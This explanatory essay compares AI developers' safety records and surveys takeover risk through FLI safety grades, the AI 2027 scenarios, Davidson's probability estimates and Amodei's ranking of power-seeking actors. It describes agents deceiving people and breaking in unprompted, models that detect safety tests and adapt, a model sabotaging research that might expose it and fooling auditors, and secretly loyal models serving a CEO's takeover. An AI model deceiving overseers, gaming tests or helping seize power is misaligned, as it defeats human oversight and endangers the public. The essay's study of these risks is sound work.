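Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, so what they did is better evidence of dangerous behaviour than a high score in a game about lying. It is also a reason not to treat Anthropic's good results elsewhere as proof that its models are safe. It can't show that Chinese models are safer, because a model with weaker hacking skills might never get far enough to try the same things.

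### Grading the developers

Audits assess what developers do to prevent such behaviour. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, assigned the grades using evidence collected up to 3 June. The grades therefore don't reflect the break-ins that companies disclosed in July.

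| Company | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | C- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | F | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D- | No |
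| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | D- | No |

The three leading American companies do better overall than every Chinese one, but xAI does worse than Z.ai and Alibaba. The American lead is smallest in the current harms area, which relies heavily on tests of the models themselves. Z.ai and Alibaba beat both Meta and xAI in that area.

Part of the gap elsewhere reflects what companies publish. One area covers information sharing, and companies get credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. Judging by the letter grades, leaving that area out would hardly change the gap between Anthropic and Z.ai. But disclosure also affects grades in the other areas, because reviewers can't give credit for precautions they don't know about. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work, and that it can't independently verify what companies report.

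It tried to make the comparison fairer by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese AI rules. The reviewers still concluded that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" about the dangers of highly advanced AI. Unlike the leading American companies, none of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, although a framework helps only if the company follows it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

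The grades for existential safety are the most relevant to AI takeover, and no company got above a D+. The leading American companies have produced more plans and research than their Chinese competitors, but the reviewers didn't think any of them was prepared for superintelligence.

### From today's models to superintelligence

A model that knows it is in a test can behave well until the test is over. According to a news summary on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page, OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI couldn't establish whether its agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real, and the agents might have behaved better if they had understood this.

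Researchers can also count only the lies they detect. Zhang and colleagues could compare an agent's claims with a complete record of a simple task. People may be unable to do this for a superintelligence that designs its own successor, because they might not understand the work well enough to notice a false claim. Training a model until it stops telling detectable lies could make it honest, or it could leave the model telling only lies that testers miss.

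A developer's record can change quickly, as the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and V4.1 Flash suggests. The developer might use new training methods to build its first superintelligence, and AI systems might do much of the research. The tests also mostly cover released models, which may not be a company's best.

Bad results are probably more informative than good ones. A company that can't stop its model from inventing a return number is unlikely to be ready for a model that hides its goals. If the company fixed that problem, it would show only that it can correct failures it can see.

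### An honest model can still serve a dictator

These tests provide almost no evidence about the risk of human takeover, which depends on what the people in charge want and who can stop them. A president could use an honest and obedient model to run a police state. A chief executive's model could help him deceive others while reporting truthfully to him.

Resistance to jailbreaking wouldn't prevent this. It makes misuse harder for outsiders, but the developer can remove the safeguards, and AISI's tests show that a government can get a version of the model without some of them. Standard tests might also miss a secret loyalty.

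The tests for censorship are slightly more relevant to takeover risk. They show that the Chinese state already gets companies to build its political preferences into their models, but a model that repeats party slogans is very different from one that would help Xi crush a rebellion.

The more useful parts of the Future of Life Institute's company audit cover whistleblower protection, military work and whether anyone can overrule a company's leaders. The institute recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the company's safety advisory group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' approval. An executive seeking power could exploit these weaknesses. But the audit grades only companies, and a government that took over one of them could replace the managers and ignore the rules that had earned the company its grade.

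## Scenarios, probability estimates and rankings by analysts

Test scores and safety grades describe AI developers as they are now, but judging which developer is most likely to lead to a takeover also requires guessing how the next few years will go. Several analysts have written down their guesses as scenarios, probability estimates or rankings of the developers they fear most.

### Two stories about one company

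*AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario by AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose researchers include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. It has had millions of readers, including US Vice President Vance, according to a 2026 forum post, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose models take over more and more of its research during 2027. OpenBrain's main foreign rival is DeepCent, in which China has concentrated almost all its computing power. DeepCent has 10% of the world's computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%, but with the help of stolen secrets it is only two months behind.

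In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging research that might expose it. The team wants to shelve the model. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and they fear that pausing on their own would give China the lead. In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, the public is furious, and the White House gets much more involved.

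AI Futures Project summarises the scenario's two endings. In the race ending, the AI builds enough robots to do without people and then kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the US government combines the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to models whose reasoning people can read, which lets them catch misalignment as it develops. They eventually build a superintelligence that obeys a few senior company and government officials, who then control humanity's future.

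A later story, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, keeps the company and the dates but assumes alignment works. In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears officials will soon push him aside. He has a private version of the company's model that refuses nothing and keeps no record of conversations, and he asks it how to make the company's future models secretly loyal to him. In August he pretends to be investigating spies and gets a few submissive employees to give him the access he lacks. Copies of his private model then retrain the next model to serve him.

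He gains power without a coup. After the 2028 election, a friendly president makes him a special adviser, and he gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people. Chinese diplomats learn to negotiate with him before they meet the president. Most people live well and technology advances quickly, though AI Futures Project stresses that such a dictatorship could also lead to brutal repression or genocide.

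### Why the timing of government control matters

In these stories, the effect of government control depends heavily on when it comes. In the slowdown ending, officials take partial control while people can still correct the AI. In the chief executive's story, the president also sets up an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but a few months too late. The committee votes on company decisions, but the model advising its members secretly works for one of them.

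The government then makes things worse by using the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power. It does the same in the slowdown ending, but here the merger sidelines the only other models that might have hindered OpenBrain's. The rival chief executives are suspicious and get permission to audit OpenBrain's model with their own AIs, but these are several months behind and the model fools them. A government that wants to merge projects should therefore let competitors and outside experts examine the leading model well before the merger, while they still have AIs good enough to find problems.

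Government contracts also cause problems earlier in the 2027 scenario. To protect OpenBrain's models from China, the Pentagon requires security clearances for everyone who works on them. The company uses this requirement to sideline or fire employees who sympathise with AI safety, in case they talk to the press. This removes some of the people most likely to raise the alarm. Britain's AI Security Institute learns nothing about the most advanced models, because its agreement with OpenBrain covers only models that the company releases.

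In AI 2027, the White House is already deeply involved before the scenario splits into two endings, so government involvement doesn't guarantee a good one. People survive in the slowdown ending because the project changes course and brings in outsiders. A company could do both voluntarily, but OpenBrain's leaders are unwilling to stop while a competitor is two months behind.

Neither story helps much in judging a Chinese developer. DeepCent never gets ahead, and its main effect on the plot is to make Americans hurry. The scenario doesn't show whether Chinese officials would have shelved Agent-4.

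### The assumptions behind the stories

The 2027 scenario depends heavily on speed. In it, AI goes from matching the best human programmers in March 2027 to outperforming people at everything in December, which leaves Congress and the courts too little time to do much. AI Futures Project has since become less confident about the dates. In July 2025 it moved its median forecast back by about a year and a half, but it still treated 2027 as a serious possibility for AI matching the best programmers.

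The two endings also don't have equal weight as forecasts, because the race ending is closer to what AI Futures Project expected given the earlier events in the story. The team wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming at a particular ending. For the slowdown ending, it was instead trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point, which it says made that ending harder to write.

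The chief executive's story needs four assumptions:

- Alignment works in time, so the most advanced models have the goals their developers give them.
- Checking a model's goals is harder than setting them, so nobody notices the plot.
- One company in one country has a commanding lead.
- The chief executive wants power and takes it when he gets the chance.

AI Futures Project thinks the first of these may well be false, and admits that it is hard to reconcile with the second. If nobody can check a model's goals, a model that seems loyal to the chief executive may have hidden goals of its own, which is the danger Filan raised.

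The assumption about the lead doesn't fit late 2026 very well, because several American companies are close together and only months ahead of Chinese ones. An intelligence explosion could change that quickly. Until then, a chief executive who tried this would face competitors with models good enough to catch him.

The first assumption also links the two kinds of takeover. If alignment is hard enough to require a government-coordinated slowdown, AI Futures Project expects officials to watch the company closely, which would make a plot by its chief executive harder. If alignment is easy, the company may never attract that much supervision. The danger from a company's leader is therefore greater in futures where its AI is less likely to escape control. A single pair of probabilities for "a company" averages over these different futures.

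AI Futures Project also thinks a government that took the danger seriously could stop insiders from planting loyalties much more easily than it could prevent misalignment. The government could require tamper-proof monitoring of everyone at the company, including the chief executive, and forbid private versions of the model that refuse nothing. These are ordinary security measures that don't require solving a scientific problem.

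### What the percentages measure

Members of the AI Futures Project team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI takeover doesn't happen. For someone who thinks AI takeover has a 50% chance, the overall probability would be between 1% and 10%.

The estimate of 2% to 20% excludes takeovers by a group of conspirators, which the team says would raise the number if included, and by a president or party leader. It also has to cover futures in which the government steps in early enough to stop the chief executive, so the risk would presumably be higher if a company reached superintelligence without any such intervention.

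Davidson told AXRP that he puts the risk of anyone taking over the United States, whether a company leader or a president, at 10%. He called the number "very made up" and said his rough probability for AI takeover was similar. He reasoned that some of the conditions seem likely, such as a very small number of companies building superintelligence with few checks on their leaders, but that it seems less likely that somebody would decide to do something outrageous and succeed.

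He suggested giving two such steps a 40% chance each, which comes to 16%, and treated this as roughly 10%. He then said the total should perhaps be higher, because a company leader and a president could each attempt it. If each had an independent 16% chance of succeeding, the combined risk would be about 29%. Since one added consideration can nearly triple the estimate, its exact value is unreliable.

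In a July 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson*, Davidson put the chance of the United States losing its democracy in the next 30 years at 10%. That is five times the chance of about 2% he gave based on existing political trends alone, ignoring AI. Much of his worry came from the lack of interest in regulating AI companies at the time and from how poorly the United States was restraining its president. He wouldn't give a probability for the next five years, but he thought AI research could be fully automated within three years and someone could take over two years after that.

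| Whose estimate | Event | Probability | Condition or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project team | A company's chief executive becomes dictator | 2% to 20% | If there is no AI takeover |
| Davidson, on AXRP | AI-enabled coup in the United States by anyone | About 10% | No period given |
| Davidson, on The Cognitive Revolution | The same | About 10% | Next 30 years |
| Davidson, on AXRP | AI takeover | About 10% | No period given |

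For China and Russia, Davidson told AXRP only that the risk is very large in the long run, because their rulers have already completed half or more of the steps. He also found it hard to see how outsiders could prevent a takeover. Refusing to sell AI to autocratic governments would probably only delay this until China could supply it.

These numbers agree fairly well, but they come from people who comment on each other's work, so they are closer to one informed opinion than to several independent ones. AI Futures Project thanks Davidson and his two co-authors for comments on its scenario and says that it draws heavily on their coup report. Davidson thanks Kokotajlo for comments on his work.

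The estimates also can't be used to compare developers. Davidson's 10% covers company leaders and presidents together, and the AI Futures Project figure covers only company leaders. Only the analysts' rankings show whom they fear most.

### Amodei's order of concern

In January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, listed the actors he thought most likely to misuse AI to seize power. Three things make an actor more worrying to him: access to AI, existing political power and a history of repression. In order of severity, he named:

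- **The Chinese Communist Party.** China is second only to the United States in AI, and its government is autocratic and already uses AI for surveillance, including against the Uyghurs. Amodei thinks it has the clearest path to an AI-enabled totalitarian state.
- **Democracies that are competitive in AI.** They need powerful AI to defend themselves, but so few people can operate it that a government might get around the safeguards that stop it from turning its army and spies on its own citizens. Some democracies are already weakening those safeguards.
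- **Other non-democratic countries with large data centres.** They can't build frontier models themselves, but they could seize the data centres on their territory and run somebody else's.
- **AI companies.** They have the models, the expertise and daily contact with up to hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

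Amodei runs Anthropic, and he calls it "somewhat awkward" to discuss the danger from companies. His conflict of interest goes further than he suggests, because he lists his own industry last and his foreign competitors' government first, and uses the list to argue for cutting off China's supply of chips, which would help Anthropic. Still, he could have left companies out, and he says that ordinary corporate governance probably can't cope with this much power. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without supervision.

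His reasons matter more than his motives, and his reason for ranking companies last is good as long as a company acts openly. It applies much less well to the chief executive in the AI Futures Project story, who secretly breaks the law and gets the government to give him everything he lacks.

The list also ranks actors partly by the power they already have, so it doesn't show who should build superintelligence first. A company without an army is a small threat today, but it could be a very large one if it alone had superintelligence. Amodei doesn't rank Chinese companies separately from the Chinese Communist Party, which makes sense if the party can overrule them.

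The ranking also excludes AI takeover, which he treats as a separate danger. He considers misalignment a real risk because training produces so many strange and unexpected behaviours, but he rejects the view that theory alone shows it to be inevitable or even probable. He doesn't claim that Chinese models are more likely to escape than his own.

Amodei also warns that even if several countries had equally powerful AI and none could conquer the others, each government could use its AI to repress its own people, who would have nothing comparable. An American victory in the race that left the Chinese government in place would not prevent this.

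In June 2026 Amodei treated governments and companies more equally, writing that AI would soon be so capable that it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He wants companies to divide power internally, and offers as one model Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He also proposes that people facing legal or regulatory action by the government have a right to use AI at least as capable as the government's. This position is more useful than the January list to anyone designing safeguards, because it doesn't require a choice between governments and companies.

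### Rankings of ways to build superintelligence

A participant in a 2024 forum discussion ranked three ways of developing superintelligence by safety. They considered a race between companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the least safe. They thought a US government project, perhaps with allies, racing China would be safer but still quite dangerous. They ranked an international coalition safest, though not certain to succeed.

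Much of this ranking depends on how long a lead each route is supposed to provide. The government project would have one to three years to make superintelligence safe, and the coalition would hope for ten or more, long enough to try methods very different from today's. The companies would be racing each other and wouldn't have that much time. But nationalisation wouldn't automatically extend today's lead from several months to several years. If a government project had the same lead as a company, this argument for preferring it would mostly disappear.

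Another participant objected that the ranking covers extinction but not permanent dictatorship, which a centralised project could make more likely. The first participant replied that power would end up centralised anyway. If an intelligence explosion gives one developer a decisive strategic advantage, and that developer can control its AI, then a company, a government or a coalition will dominate. This reply is reasonable if all those conditions hold. But if several developers stay close in capability, centralising them creates a concentration of power that might never have existed otherwise.

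AI Futures Project now recommends something closer to a coalition. In its July 2026 plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would advance slowly towards superintelligence, which would arrive around 2040. The companies would disclose everything except their model weights so that outsiders could check their work. Even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the forum post that describes the plan.

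Under this plan, companies develop the AI, governments make sure that nobody rushes, and neither country's companies get far ahead, so none of the four developer types wins. The plan addresses both kinds of takeover because it allows more time for alignment and leaves no single person in charge. The difficulty is getting the two governments to agree. Kokotajlo told Axios that he recommends the plan even though its audience will probably not listen.

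Public opinion doesn't show which ranking is right. The Gallup poll mentioned earlier measured approval of the United States and China, and people could approve of a country's leadership without trusting it with superintelligence. They might also trust neither a government nor the companies it regulates.

### Would a human dictator be worse than a misaligned AI?

A ranking of developers also depends on how human takeover compares with AI takeover. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Davidson argues that rule by some humans might be worse than rule by a misaligned AI, though many people assume that any human would be better.

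His starting point is that an average future AI may live up to human moral standards better than an average person. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and people still profit from behaving badly when nobody is watching. Developers can watch an AI far more closely during training and reward it for being kind and honest.

The comparison has to be between an AI that seizes power and a human who seizes power, because an average AI or an average person wouldn't take over. This could reverse the result of comparing averages. Nobody knows much about the values of future AI systems, so those values could turn out much better or much worse than expected.

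An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the values of AI systems and humans are scored on a scale where higher is better, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30, and humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 15. If only those scoring below 20 would seize power, the AI systems that did so would average about 6 and the humans about 14. An AI that took over would therefore have worse values, on average, than a human who did, even though AI systems have better values overall.

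Davidson doesn't think this settles the matter, because whether someone seizes power depends partly on how good their goals are but more on whether they respect laws and other people's authority. An AI takeover would prove that training had failed to make the AI accept human control. It would be weaker evidence that training had failed to give the AI decent values, because the AI might have seized power to do something most people would consider good.

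Davidson expects a human who seizes power to be self-obsessed and perhaps vengeful or sadistic, whereas an AI has no obvious reason to enjoy cruelty. A dictator with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less to gain from hurting people, which might make him milder. But he could make enormous mistakes that a superintelligent AI would avoid, unless he took his own AI's advice.

Davidson tentatively leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, but he identifies a serious weakness in his own argument. Developers will increasingly train AI on long automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. An AI with the resulting drives might fill the future with efficient projects that nobody values.

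Readers raised several objections. One was that reinforcement learning often produces goals the developers never intended, which in a complex system may make no sense to humans. Another was that current models behave well in the situations they were trained for, which don't include having just taken over the world. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 strengthen both objections, because the developers had also trained those models to behave well.

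The most important objection seems to be that a misaligned AI might kill everyone, which hardly any human wants to do. Even a terrible dictatorship leaves survivors who might someday live under something better. One reader replied that dictators have so far needed other people, and that a ruler who could replace everyone with AI companions he preferred might kill nearly everyone too. Others thought that even the worst people want love, admiration or fear from other humans and wouldn't be satisfied with imitations.

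Extinction seems much more likely under a misaligned AI than under a human ruler, so someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives should consider human takeover less bad than AI takeover. Someone more afraid of deliberate cruelty that lasts forever could reasonably conclude the opposite, as several readers did.

### The identity of the dictator

How bad a human takeover would be also depends on who takes over. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that ten rulers would be much better than one, because they would hold more varied moral views and have to compromise. By this standard, the committee in the slowdown ending is bad, but better than the lone chief executive in the later story.

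Davidson also expects the head of an AI company to be a more competent dictator than a head of state. He doubts, for example, that President Trump would give up tariffs if a very smart AI told him they were harming the economy, since Trump already ignores experts who say so and could program his AI to agree with him. A dictator's competence helps people if he wants them to flourish, but it also helps a cruel ruler get what he wants. Davidson puts more weight on whether the ruler is open-minded enough to let people with other ideas live by them, which nobody can predict from the person's job.

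Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a democratic United States with superintelligence probably wouldn't take everything for itself, because many influential Americans value trade and other countries' independence, and American companies would compete to sell AI cheaply abroad. An American dictator could order those companies to charge the highest possible price, and could use the country's whole advantage to dominate the world. Even without the threat of invasion, people outside the United States therefore have a large stake in preventing an American coup.

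### A worked example

The formula from the beginning combines these judgements. In an invented example, a company has a 20% chance of causing an AI takeover, and if it avoids one, there is a 5% chance of a human takeover. The state in this example is more careful with its AI but easier for its leader to abuse, so both of its chances are 15%.

An AI takeover counts as 1. If a human takeover is half as bad, the expected losses are:

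**company: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.220**

**state: 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.214**

The state is slightly safer. If the two takeovers are equally bad, the company is clearly safer.

| Badness of human takeover | Company | State | Safer developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.220 | 0.214 | State |
| 0.57 | 0.223 | 0.223 | About equal |
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.278 | Company |
| 1.2 | 0.248 | 0.303 | Company |

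Two people could agree on every probability here and still disagree about who should build superintelligence. Someone who considers extinction far worse than dictatorship would choose a government, while someone who shares Davidson's view would choose a company.

Small changes in the probabilities matter just as much. If the state's chance of an AI takeover were 10% instead of 15%, a human takeover would have to be about 1.05 times as bad as an AI takeover for the company to be the better choice. If the state were no better than the company at controlling its AI, the company would be safer even if a human takeover were only slightly bad.

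The result also depends on the company's 5%. If the two kinds of takeover are equally bad, the company is no longer safer once its chance of a human takeover reaches about 10%. The AI Futures Project team's guesses for a takeover by a chief executive range from 2% to 20%, so members of the team could disagree about whether the company is safer.

The state in the example has working courts and elections. In a country where a small group already rules, the chance of a permanent dictatorship could be far above 15%. If it were 50%, with everything else unchanged, the company would be safer unless a human takeover were less than about 13% as bad as an AI takeover.

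The example also assumes that a chief executive and a head of state would make equally bad dictators. If a chief executive's rule counts as 0.5, the state loses its advantage once its leader's rule counts as more than about 0.55.
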